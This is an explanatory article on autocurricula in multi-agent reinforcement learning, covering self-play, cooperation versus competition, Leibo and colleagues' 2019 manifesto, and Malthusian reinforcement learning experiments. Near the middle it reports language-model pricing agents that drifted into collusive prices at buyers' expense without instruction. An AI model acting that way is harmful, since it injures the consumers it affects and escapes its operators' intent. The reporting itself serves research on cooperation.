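# Autocurricula from competing agents, and why competitive self-play does not directly teach cooperation

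## What are self-play, curricula and the different kinds of game?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs called agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. When the agents compete, each one's progress makes the others' task harder. One agent finds an attack, another finds a defence, and the attack stops working, so training can keep getting harder without anyone writing new tasks. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) named such a sequence of challenges, which learners create for one another, an autocurriculum.

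The best-known products of such training are programs that learned to play games like chess and Go better than any human by practising against copies of themselves. Chess is unusual, though, because nothing that happens in it is good for both players, while most dealings between people offer something to both sides. A common view in the field is that learning to beat opponents does not teach an agent to work with a partner, at least not directly. The strength of the case for that view depends on the game, the partner and what "cooperation" means.

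### Reward, policy and curriculum

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent observes the state of its environment (such as the position on a board), takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It chooses actions using its policy, which gives each available action a probability in each state. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the expected total of future rewards. Later rewards usually count for a little less, so the total is $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every move before the end.

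The standard model for more than one agent is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines it by a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. All agents act at once, and their joint action affects both the next state and each agent's reward. Because the other agents are also learning, a policy that got high rewards early in training may do badly later, even though the rules have not changed. The textbook lists this drift, called non-stationarity, among the main difficulties of the field, but autocurricula also arise from it.

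A curriculum is usually an ordered sequence of tasks that someone has designed. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, give the example of Quick Chess, a set of games for teaching children. The first game uses a 5×5 board and only pawns, the second adds the king, later games add more pieces or a larger board, and the last is full chess. When an agent plays itself, nobody has to design the sequence, because the opponent's current skill sets the task. Narvekar and colleagues count this as a curriculum too, one that researchers had been using without calling it that. The term may be slightly misleading, because a new challenge need not be a harder one, as Sun, Chang and colleagues (2023) point out in *MatrixWorld*.

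### Three kinds of game

Most of the theory can be illustrated with single-state games in which each player chooses once, at the same time. These games can be written as tables. The three below come from Albrecht and colleagues. One player picks the row and the other picks the column. Where a cell holds two numbers, the row player's payoff comes first.

In a zero-sum game one side's gain is always the other side's equal loss. Rock-paper-scissors is the usual example:

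| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Paper** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Scissors** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the policy that earns a player the most against a given set of other players' policies. Player $i$'s best response to the others' policies $\pi_{-i}$ is $\arg\max_{\pi_i} U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$, where $U_i$ is $i$'s expected return. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to someone who always plays rock is to play paper. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of policies in which everyone is playing a best response to everyone else, so no player gains by changing alone. In the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with probability one third, and each has an expected return of 0.

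In a common-payoff game all players receive the same reward, so one number per cell is enough:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 10 |

This game has three equilibria. Both players can choose A, both can choose B, or both can toss a fair coin, which earns them only 5 on average. Because the table gives no reason to prefer A or B, the players can easily choose differently and get nothing, even though their interests don't conflict.

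A mixed-motive game is one in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The most famous is the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −5 | −3, −3 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 0 and cooperating earns −1. If the other player defects, defecting earns −3 and cooperating earns −5. Defecting is the best response either way, so the only equilibrium has both players at −3, when both could have had −1. A mixed-motive game in which each player gains by defecting, but all do worse if all defect, is called a social dilemma. Repeating the game makes more strategies possible, because a policy can then depend on earlier moves. For instance, a player who uses tit-for-tat copies the other's last move, so anyone who defects against that player faces defection in the next round and earns less.

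Not every mixed-motive game is a social dilemma. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a football team. If the players care only about winning, their interests coincide. If each player also earns a bonus for every goal they score, the game becomes mixed-motive, because a player who ought to pass may prefer to shoot, although goals still help the team. If the rival manager then offers a far larger sum to whichever player first scores an own goal, each player's interest conflicts with the team's, and the game becomes a social dilemma.

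Pure conflict is rare among possible games. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) draw on a classification of the 144 distinct games in which two players each have two options and rank the outcomes. They find some common interest in the overwhelming majority. Adding a third player makes pure conflict even rarer, since two of the three can usually gain by working together. Conflict is more prominent in research. Using keywords as a rough guide, they found that around 10–15% of multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics papers.

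### Self-play, populations and conventions

Self-play means training an agent in games against, or alongside, current or past copies of itself. Researchers also use the term more loosely. Albrecht and colleagues separate "policy self-play", in which one policy plays itself, from "algorithm self-play", in which the agents use the same learning method but may end up with quite different policies. Most of the famous results come from policy self-play. An early example, TD-Gammon, reached champion level at backgammon in the 1990s. An agent that plays itself learns to exploit the weaknesses in its own play and then to remove them, and in a two-player contest its opponent is always about as good as it is, as *MAESTRO* (2023) notes. Researchers have also devised rules for choosing among past opponents.

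Population training uses a group of agents instead of the single copy. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a version in which pairs from the group train together for a while, and then copies of the best performers, with slightly altered training settings, replace the worst. The resulting agents may still not handle a wider range of partners, because they train only with one another and the group may be less varied than one would expect from its size.

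If self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium, as Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) observe in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. The A-or-B game has at least two good equilibria. Hu and colleagues use a larger version of this game, in which two players each pull one of ten identical levers and score a point if they pick the same one. Strangers who have agreed on nothing can only guess, so they match one time in ten on average. A pair that trains together soon matches every time, because both players learn to pull, say, the fourth lever. Their choice is a convention, like driving on the left. It is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if all partners use it.

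A convention that looks like skill during training can be of little use with a new partner, meaning a human or agent that the agent did not train with. Cross-play is an easy way to test for this. It pairs agents from separate training runs and measures how well they do together. Hu and colleagues tried it on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and must rely on hints. One type of agent averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partner from its own training run, but only 2.52 with partners from other runs of the same method.

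### Three things called cooperation

When people ask whether competition teaches cooperation, they may have any of three abilities in mind.

One is coordinating with a partner who shares the goal, as in the lever game or Hanabi. The players have no reason to cheat, so the only difficulty is predicting what the partner will do and being predictable in return. Chess gives an agent no practice at coordinating because it has no partner. A common-payoff game does, but under self-play the agent's only partner is a copy of itself.

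Choosing not to exploit others in a social dilemma is a different problem. An agent can predict its partner perfectly and still defect, and the prediction may even help it do so. Self-play does not prevent this. If each copy adjusts its policy to raise its own reward, both will learn to defect in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, even if neither misunderstands the other, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium. A designer can avoid this by rewarding both copies with the sum of their payoffs, but that turns the dilemma into a common-payoff game and leaves open how the agent should behave towards someone whose reward is separate.

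Cooperation can also mean teamwork against a rival team. Dafoe and colleagues note that in a zero-sum contest between two teams, such as Capture the Flag or the video game Dota 2, the members of each team have purely common interests. Competition rewards cooperation here because teams that work together well win more often. Leibo and colleagues likewise expect rivalry between groups to align the interests of each group's members. Competitive training can therefore teach cooperation within a team, but it is doubtful whether that teamwork survives a change of team-mates. Teams that mixed humans with AI agents have done well in both games, but Carroll and colleagues suspect that this may be due more to the agents' individual ability than to coordination with the humans.

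### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The argument against competitive self-play is really two arguments, and writers often run them together.

Dafoe and colleagues state without qualification that two-player zero-sum games give agents no opportunity to learn how to cooperate. This is close to true by definition, because no outcome in these games is better for both players than another, so training can never reward an agent for finding one. The agent may still learn something useful. Predicting what another player will do next is a skill both in chess and in a shared kitchen, though how much of it carries over has to be tested by experiment. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) leaves room for some transfer, saying more carefully that getting better at zero-sum games is unlikely to be the most promising route to mutually beneficial outcomes.

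The other claim is that self-play, moved to a cooperative game, produces agents that work well only with themselves. Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait, and serve the soup. Both cooks receive the same reward for each soup, so competition played no part in the results. Agents from self-play and from population training did very well when paired with themselves. When paired with a program that imitated human players, they did much worse than agents that had trained with a model of human play. The pattern was the same but weaker with real human partners.

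The two claims need separate evidence, and the problems they describe need separate remedies. The Hanabi scores show that a convention can fail outside the pair that formed it, but not whether a chess program would cooperate well. Switching from chess to Overcooked supplies the missing reward for cooperation but not the missing partners. Testing the claim about reward requires training agents on a competitive game and then measuring them on a cooperative one. To test the claim about partners, researchers can keep the game fixed and change who the agents play with.

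## What did Leibo and colleagues argue in 2019?

The word "autocurriculum" comes from a manifesto that reports no new experiments. Leibo and three colleagues at the AI company DeepMind wanted to explain where new abilities come from, in evolution as well as in machine learning. They thought much of the answer was that learners change one another's surroundings. They did not argue that competition is enough, or that it is poor training for cooperation.

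### The problem problem

The manifesto defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to a diverse set of complex environments, so an agent's environments limit how intelligent it can become. Researchers had by then built detailed 3D worlds in which agents learned to find their way through mazes, forage over rough ground and pass memory tests. But someone had to build each world, which is much like designing a video game. Leibo and colleagues call this bottleneck the "problem problem".

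They illustrate it with a solitary version of Go. One player puts black stones on a 19×19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a learner who has found it has nothing left to learn. Now let a second player put down a white stone after each black one. The white stones get in the way of the black ones, and a trivial puzzle turns into a game that has occupied millions of people for thousands of years. Nearly all of the added difficulty comes from the opponent. (A second player doesn't always help this much. Noughts and crosses has two players, and most children soon exhaust it.)

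Leibo and colleagues suggest that evolution needed no designer to supply it with problems because each species is part of the environment of others. For example, early photosynthesising organisms released most of the oxygen that many later organisms came to depend on. Human culture similarly changes the rules people have to live by.

### How one player's strategy becomes another's task

An agent in a rich environment has to learn both a strategy, such as cooperating or defecting, and how to carry it out. Leibo and colleagues call these the strategic choice and the implementation policy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma table the difference disappears, because defecting is a single move. In a simulated fishery, overfishing and holding back each take hundreds of small movements, and an agent may need a long time to get good at either.

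What is worth learning depends on what the others do. One of the manifesto's diagrams shows a row player changing from strategy A to strategy B. The column player's payoffs are:

| | Column player carries out A | Column player carries out B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player chooses A** | a | a |
| **Row player chooses B** | c | d |

While the row player keeps to A, the column player earns *a* either way, so the rewards favour neither strategy. Once the row player switches, one strategy earns more. If *d* is larger than *c*, the column player has a reason to learn B, which may require skills it has never practised. Leibo and colleagues call this a challenge, which they define as a change in a policy's value relative to other policies. A challenge can be beneficial. For example, animals that drift to an uninhabited island may find that a way of foraging that failed on the crowded mainland works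 there.

Once the column player has learned B, the row player's best response may change, which gives the column player a new task, and so on. This sequence of tasks is the autocurriculum. According to the manifesto, it is valuable because it can free a learner from a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve even though a very different policy would do better. In a world that never changes, an agent can stay stuck there indefinitely.

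The usual remedy for getting stuck is deliberate exploration. Instead of exploiting, which means taking the action it currently rates highest, the agent sometimes tries another, for instance at random. This usually reduces reward in the short run, so the designer has to decide how much the agent should explore. Leibo and colleagues describe an alternative they call "exploration by exploitation". The agent always takes the action that looks best, but the other agents keep changing, so the best action changes too and leads the agent into new situations. Similarly, a chess player who wins with the same opening every week has no need to try another until the rest of the club learns to beat it.

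Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) point out in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that even a designer who escapes the trade-off between exploring and exploiting must still choose where to explore. Under exploration by exploitation, the other agents' behaviour determines where an agent explores.

The mechanism looks weaker when a new behaviour requires more than one agent. Leibo and colleagues note that an agent is very unlikely to discover a complex behaviour by chance, and that the odds get exponentially worse when several agents have to discover one together. Suppose two cooks would serve more soup if one passed onions over the counter to the other. If one starts passing onions and the other doesn't pick them up, the reward goes down and the first cook learns to stop.

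### Challenges from rivals and from inside the group

Leibo and colleagues use "adaptive unit" for anything that evolves or learns, such as a species, a reinforcement-learning agent or a society. Many units consist of smaller ones, as bodies consist of cells and villages of people. They call a challenge exogenous when it comes from competition with other units at the same level, as between two chess players, and endogenous when it comes from conflict or miscoordination among a group's own members. One of their examples of an endogenous challenge is cancer, in which cells that escape the body's controls multiply at the expense of the whole. The same conflict can be either kind, depending on the level considered. When two fishers race for the last fish, each is an exogenous challenge to the other, but their rivalry is an endogenous challenge to their village.

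Cooperation enters the theory through the endogenous kind. In a shared fishery, each fisher keeps all of any extra catch but bears only part of the harm from depletion, so they all keep fishing until the stock collapses. One fisher's restraint is too small to save it, and Leibo and colleagues conclude that an innovation by a single individual cannot solve the problem. A large enough share of the group has to change together, and one way to achieve this is through an institution, which they define as a system of rules, norms or beliefs. The group might punish anyone who takes too much, for example. But each member would rather leave the punishing to others, so solving one dilemma tends to create another, and the resulting series of dilemmas is also an autocurriculum.

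Leibo and colleagues therefore treat the difficulty of cooperating, as well as competition, as a source of new challenges. "There is more to being human than competition", they write. Anyone who cites the manifesto for the view that competition will produce every useful ability has misread it.

### Where the case against competitive training came from

Soon afterwards, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) objected in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* that research on two-player zero-sum games avoids the whole notion of cooperating with other players. They added that a player in such a game has an optimal strategy that guarantees a certain average result against anybody, so in principle the player does not need to adapt to a particular opponent.

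They then showed that adding a third player makes cooperation useful but does not ensure that agents learn it. In their game "Matching", each of three players chooses one of two actions. If all three choose the same action, each gets a third of a point. If one differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others get half a point each. The total is always one point, so what one player gains the others lose. Suppose one player always chooses the first action. The other two could both choose the second and get half a point each. In the experiment, pairs of reinforcement learners that did not start out doing this drifted to the first action and got only a third each, because a player who switches alone gets nothing.

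Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma, and they found one in 54% of 1,000 randomly generated three-player games. Their definition of a social dilemma is looser than the usual one, because a player's fear of being let down is enough to qualify. In Matching, nobody gains by betraying an ally, which makes the learners' failure more striking. Agents that could sign contracts with one another did better in a related game that modelled economic competition.

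Leibo, Hughes and Graepel, three of the manifesto's four authors, later co-wrote the paper by Dafoe and colleagues, which holds that two-player zero-sum games leave no room for cooperation. The two positions are compatible, because a process can generate endless new tasks without any of them rewarding cooperation. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* suggests that researchers may have chosen such games partly because opponents' skill provides a natural curriculum.

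The other criticism, that self-play prepares agents badly for new partners, also comes from later work, such as *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). The 2019 manifesto barely mentions this problem and discusses self-play almost entirely as a way to train opponents.

### Cycles, and what might break them

Leibo and colleagues also asked whether autocurricula would generate enough diversity to solve the problem problem, and answered "Perhaps not." In a game like rock-paper-scissors, a population can move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, so agents keep facing real challenges without making lasting progress. An agent that forgets how to beat an old strategy may have to learn it again. In games with few strategies, they expected learning to approach an equilibrium, after which no new challenges arise. The 2025 paper *Inclusive Fitness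 as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* takes a more hopeful view, arguing that an autocurriculum could in theory allow innovation without bound, limited only by the environment's range of strategies and the agents' capacity to learn. That second limit is broad, because it includes agents forgetting what they have learned.

The theory so far also doesn't explain why only humans have built cities, since other animals compete and live in groups too. Leibo and colleagues propose that the difference is humans' exceptionally long cultural memory, which lets people keep old discoveries and build on them instead of cycling through the same ones. They sketch two feedback loops, each joining a source of challenges to a ratchet that preserves the solutions.

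In the cumulative-culture loop, a growing population puts pressure on limited resources. People compete, and some find better ways to live, which others copy. More people then survive, so the population grows again. A large society is also less likely to lose a craft when a master of it dies. The loop can run until the population reaches a limit that further innovation can't raise.

The self-domestication loop begins when a group grows, which gives its members more opportunities to free-ride or bully. Small-scale societies have sometimes killed violent members, and over many generations this may have made humans less aggressive, much as breeding turned wolves into dogs. Calmer people tolerate strangers better, which may have allowed communication, and eventually language, to develop. Language then makes it easier to gossip about offenders and organise their punishment, so institutions can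 accumulate.

These loops are the most speculative part of the manifesto. The argument for them rests on anthropology, archaeology and models of cultural evolution, and the manifesto lists how to set them up in a computer as an open question. The evidence for competition between two players is much stronger. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by self-play, rediscovered several standard sequences of moves known to human experts and later dropped some of them for new variations. For more than two players, the main support was Malthusian reinforcement learning, a method in which successful groups of agents grow and so increase competition for resources.

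The manifesto describes only "hints" of institutions. The clearest came from an experiment that Hughes and others published in 2018. Some agents learned to punish those who took too much from a common resource, but the researchers had given the punishing agents a built-in dislike of unequal rewards, so the punishment did not arise from self-interest alone.

### What became of the programme

Leibo returned to the subject with Duéñez-Guzmán and other colleagues in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*. By then, large language models had shifted the question to a shortage of data. The paper argues that a model trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped to launch quantum physics, could not have predicted its result. To go beyond existing knowledge, learners have to produce new data, and interacting with others can keep that data new. The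 paper calls the hoped-for result "compounding innovation".

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues are also more direct about the limits of competition. As players of a two-player zero-sum game improve, they say, the policies worth considering shrink to a small set that beat one another in a cycle, and the agents stop having new experiences. Population pressure keeps agents searching, but cooperative equilibria "often remain unattainable". To supply what competition lacks, they turn to lasting relationships between individuals, culture, and groups that become units in their own right, as cells did when they formed bodies. Each of these mechanisms had achieved only partial success in machines, and the proposal to combine them is still a conjecture.

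Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), a team that included Hughes and Leibo, tested one part of the cultural hypothesis directly in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*. They trained agents in successive generations. Each new agent learned by trial and error in its own copy of a small task, where it could at first watch the best agent of the previous generation. The researchers gradually removed the older agent, so that by the end the learner acted alone. The tasks were guessing a sequence of digits, visiting goals in the right order on a 7×7 grid, and finding short routes between cities. On all of them, the generations together outperformed a single agent with the same total experience. In one version of the digit task, agents needed only one handover between generations to beat an agent that had trained alone for as long as five generations.

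Agents that practised with overly accurate demonstrators later accumulated less, apparently because they had come to rely on the demonstrator and explored too little. This fits the manifesto's view that the ratchet needs a supply of innovations. But the experiments did not include the challenges that are supposed to drive the ratchet. The older agent was frozen and did not respond to the learner, the agents did not compete for resources, and Cook and colleagues left cooperative rewards to future work.

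In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language models play a repeated game in which players can donate to one another. The better-performing half of the agents survived each of ten generations, and newcomers wrote their strategies after hearing the survivors' advice. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes that, given this design, the changes could have come from a bias in how the models rewrite strategies rather than from selection.

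By 2026 the idea had entered discussions of much more capable AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind report that Leibo and Graepel co-wrote. It counts autocurricula among the weak forms of recursive self-improvement already happening, along with AI-assisted chip design and the automatic tuning of training settings. It also cites the manifesto when discussing what to do if human-written training data runs out.

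Leibo's other paper of that year, *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026), is more pessimistic. It warns of "antisocial autocurricula", and Trivedi and colleagues argue that competitive pressure is not enough by itself to produce cooperation. They say selection can produce it when the same identifiable partners meet repeatedly, reputation and punishment work, and selection has time to act before the damage builds up. They think AI systems in use often fail these conditions, because many interactions are anonymous and a developer can retrain a system or release it under another name. One of their examples is sellers' pricing agents built on language models, which have in a sense learned to cooperate at buyers' expense by settling on prices above the competitive level without anyone telling them to collude.

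## How does Malthusian reinforcement learning use population growth as a curriculum?

In 1798 the economist Thomas Malthus argued that when people became richer, their population grew until it had used up the gain. *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a training method. When a group of agents earns high rewards in one copy of a game, more of its members play in that copy later, so a strategy that worked with a few players then has to work with many.

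The spread of humans out of Africa inspired Malthusian reinforcement learning. By 14,500 years ago, people lived in almost every climate on land. Leibo and colleagues attribute this largely to climate change and population growth, and see no evidence that curiosity played a part. Designers of learning agents, however, often rely on artificial curiosity, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

### Species, islands and two timescales

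The method runs many copies of a game in parallel. Each copy is called an island, and the whole set is called an archipelago. Every individual belongs to a species, whose members all use the same neural network as their policy. Members act separately because each sees only its own surroundings, and each earns only its own reward. The network learns from the experience of all the species' members, on every island.

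Learning happens on two timescales. On the fast, "behavioural" timescale, individuals move, eat and collect rewards within an episode, one play of the game from start to finish. The slow, "ecological" timescale advances one step per episode. At each step, the algorithm compares how well a species did on different islands and adjusts how many of its members to send to each.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
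| $i$, $N_I$ | an island; the number of islands |
| $l$, $L$ | a species; the number of species |
| $K$, $M = K/L$ | the number of individuals in total; the number in each species |
| $e$ | the current step of ecological time |
| $\phi^l_{i,e}$ | fitness: the average total reward of species $l$'s members on island $i$ in that episode, or 0 if none were there |
| $w^l_i$, $w^l_e$ | species $l$'s weight for island $i$; the list of all its weights at time $e$ |
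| $\mu^l(i)$ | species $l$'s share on island $i$, meaning the probability that a member goes there |
| $\alpha$ | the step size, which sets how fast the shares change |
| $\eta$ | the strength of the entropy term |

The shares come from a softmax, a formula that turns any list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$\mu^l(i) = \frac{\exp(w^l_i)}{\sum_{j} \exp(w^l_j)}$$

Here $j$ runs over all $N_I$ islands. After each episode the weights change as follows:

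$$w^l_{e+1} = w^l_e + \alpha \sum_{i} \nabla_{w^l}\, \mu^l(i)\,\big(\phi^l_{i,e} - \eta \log \mu^l(i)\big)$$

The symbol $\nabla_{w^l}$ stands for the slopes of a share with respect to each of the species' weights. An island where the species earned more than elsewhere gains weight. The term $-\eta \log \mu^l(i)$ gets larger as a share gets smaller, so it favours islands that the species has nearly abandoned and keeps a few members on them. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread, hence the name "entropy term". (Leibo and colleagues describe the update as minimising a loss, but with a plus sign in front of $\alpha$ it maximises the average of the expression in brackets.)

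The total population never grows. Before each episode, the algorithm places a species' members by drawing $M$ times from its shares across the islands, so the amount of computation stays fixed and a gain on one island means a loss on others. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that this models migration rather than population growth.

### One update by hand

Suppose a species is split evenly between two islands, and both weights are 0. Its fitness is 10 on the first island and 6 on the second. The step size is 0.1.

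With a softmax, a share's slope with respect to its own weight is $\mu(1-\mu)$, which is 0.25 here. Its slope with respect to the other island's weight is −0.25. The entropy terms cancel because the shares are equal. The first island's weight therefore changes by

$$0.1 \times (0.25 \times 10 - 0.25 \times 6) = 0.1$$

and the second island's weight by −0.1. The first island's new share is

$$\frac{\exp(0.1)}{\exp(0.1) + \exp(-0.1)} \approx 0.55$$

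If the species has 960 members, the expected number on the first island rises from 480 to about 528.

If the fitnesses stayed at 10 and 6, the share would keep rising until the entropy term balanced the difference, at about 93.5% with $\eta = 1.5$. In a game with limited resources, though, newcomers compete with those already there and fitness falls. If it falls below the fitness on the other island, the same rule sends individuals away again. The island can hold a larger population only if its inhabitants learn to live at the higher density. If they do, more individuals arrive, and this cycle of crowding and adaptation is the curriculum. In the experiments, the step size was 0.0001 or less, so crowding increased gradually.

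### How a crowd got clams out of a trap

Leibo and colleagues used a game called Clamity to test whether this pressure helps individuals explore. Young clams start near the middle of a 36×60 grid and swim until they choose to settle, after which they cannot move. A settled clam grows a shell and filters food until the end of the 250-step episode. The bigger the shell, the more food the clam gets. Patches of extra nutrients lie more than ten steps from the start, and the best plan is to swim quickly to one and settle there.

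A clam trained alone learns to settle at once instead of searching for a patch, because settling slightly sooner always brings slightly more reward. A clam that settles at step 19 has 231 steps left to feed, one more than if it had settled at step 20. It can see only seven squares in each direction, and to find a patch it would have to swim the same way for several steps with nothing new coming into view.

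Crowding changes the rewards because shells that touch become unhealthy and filter no food. Clams that swim away from the others therefore do better, and in a large enough crowd some reach the patches. After that, the patches make the journey worthwhile even for a clam with no neighbours. This is an example of what the 2019 manifesto calls exploration by exploitation. But Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that the search is limited because it depends on competition, and a clam with plenty of room has no reason to look further.

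Leibo and colleagues gave each species an additional island where one member played alone, to test whether agents retained what they had learned on crowded islands. They reported scores only from these solitary islands, although nearly all of the training experience came from the species' 960 members on the shared islands. The Malthusian agents found the patches and consistently kept using them.

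Two single-agent methods failed. One used the same settings but trained on 32 islands in parallel, with a single agent on each. The other added a curiosity bonus, which rewarded the agent when it failed to predict what it would observe next. Agents with this bonus occasionally reached a patch, mostly early in training, but too rarely to show up in their smoothed scores.

Population growth itself may not have been essential. In most of the Malthusian runs, the population of the best islands levelled off at around 32, so Leibo and colleagues also trained agents in fixed groups of 32. These agents found the patches too, though apparently less consistently, and their scores later fell back to what a clam gets by settling at once. Crowding therefore seems to explain most of the escape from the trap, while a changing population makes the escape more reliable. A changing population also saves the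 designer from guessing the right group size, which the fixed runs took from the Malthusian results.

*Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) supports the point about crowding. In its simulated world, agents search for food and water and earn 1 point for every time step they survive. The researchers capped the population instead of linking it to success. On a fixed map, agents covered more ground as the cap rose, and groups with separate networks spread into different regions. When agents from different runs were put into the same world, those from runs with larger populations consistently outlived the rest. Those runs also had more species, so this test does not separate the effect of population size from that of the number of species. On randomly generated maps, populations of every size explored adequately, and the difference in exploration was harder to see.

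*The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (2021) describes a later test with population caps of 4, 32 and 256, in which agents trained in small populations overcrowded the map and starved when placed in larger ones. Suarez and colleagues call competition "a curriculum magnifier", not a curriculum in itself, because crowding can only push agents towards what the environment contains. For example, Clamity without its nutrient patches would teach clams only to spread out.

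### Four species against one

The other experiment tested whether Malthusian training helps agents find a division of labour. Its game, Allelopathy, is named after the way some plants suppress others with chemicals. The players are animals that eat two types of shrub, each of which slows the other's growth. In the unbiased version, where the two types are equally common, an animal's reward rises as it keeps eating the same type, up to a maximum of 250, and drops to 1 when it switches, so animals get more reward by specialising. An animal that eats only type A also removes shrubs that hold back type B, which helps the animals that eat B.

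In the biased version, type A is much more common, but its reward stops rising at 8, while the reward for type B can reach 250. Specialists in B are clearly better off, but each kind of specialist does better when the other is present. Leibo and colleagues class this version as a social dilemma.

The researchers placed 960 individuals on 60 islands, either as a single species or as four species of 240, and also ran versions with fixed island populations. In both games the four species earned the most, in total and per individual. Island populations reached the same final size with one species or four, but with four they grew more slowly and the return per individual stayed higher. The main graphs show the best island at each point in training rather than the average, although sample islands plotted separately gave consistent results.

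Competition for resources therefore produced behaviour that benefits others. But the animal that eats A helps those that eat B by feeding itself, and gives nothing up for them. Each small step towards specialising raises its own reward, so it can learn to specialise by ordinary trial and error. The cook who starts passing onions before anyone picks them up has no such incentive. Even in the biased version, some animals may start eating A just because too many others are already after B.

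Leibo and colleagues also did not pair species from separate runs, so each species was tested only with partners it had trained with. We can't tell from the scores whether a specialist in A that met a second specialist in A would switch to B, or whether the two would keep competing for the same shrubs.

### Why one shared policy finds different roles hard

Leibo and colleagues give two reasons why a single species did worse. One network has to learn both behaviours, and it also has to learn a rule for choosing between them. For example, an agent might become a blacksmith when it stands on the left and a farmer when it stands on the right. Such a rule is difficult to learn if agents see little of what the others are doing. With separate species, one that starts with a slight preference for A by chance gets better at eating A, which gives its neighbour more incentive to eat B. The population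 shares then determine how many agents specialise in each food, so the designer does not have to set those numbers.

Whether different roles are worth having depends on the reward. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) prove this for teams that divide their effort among tasks in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*. Suppose four agents each have one unit of effort to spend on four tasks. A task's score is the largest effort that any one agent puts into it, and the team earns its lowest task score. If all four behave alike, they do best by spending a quarter of their effort on each task, which earns 0.25. If each specializes in a different task, the team earns 1. If a task's score is instead the smallest effort that any agent puts into it, specialists have no advantage. Amir and colleagues also found, in a navigation game, that the gap between shared and separate networks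 disappeared once agents with a shared network could sense one another. This is consistent with the explanation that the difficulty is deciding who does what.

Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, measured the difficulty directly in two simple common-payoff games. One rewards agents for choosing different actions and the other for choosing the same action. These are the average scores:

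| | Different actions, 2 agents | Different actions, 16 agents | Same action, 2 agents | Same action, 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate networks** | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| **One shared network** | 0.50 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Shared network with a label for each agent** | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

Sharing a network helps greatly when agents should act alike, but is otherwise a serious hindrance. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which the harm from sharing grows exponentially with the number of agents. However, Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a shared network can converge to optimal policies if each agent's input includes an identifying label. The table suggests that this can be hard to achieve in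 practice, since labels raised the score of 16 agents only from 0.06 to 0.13.

Tessera and colleagues trace the problem to conflicting updates. When two agents see nearly the same thing but need to act differently, a change that helps one can undo what the network has learned for the other. They add a second network that generates a separate set of policy weights for each agent. In tasks that call for different roles, this method performed as well as fully separate networks.

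Experiments with larger models give mixed results. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), seven language-model agents, each with its own small set of additional weights, played Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river. Nobody assigned roles, but three agents became cleaners and ate nothing, three ate 57 to 60 apples each, and one hardly moved. Separate weights were not enough to sustain this split, which collapsed when the agents had to write out map coordinates instead of choosing from a short menu of options.

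*Avalon-M1* (2026), however, describes a single policy that learned from collective rewards to assign copies of itself to different jobs. In software projects, the share of building roles fell by 25.8 percentage points during training, while the share of lead roles rose by 11.5 points and that of checking roles by 13.5. Assigning the jobs explicitly may make this possible, since a copy that is told its role does not have to infer it by watching the others.

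### Limits and later uses

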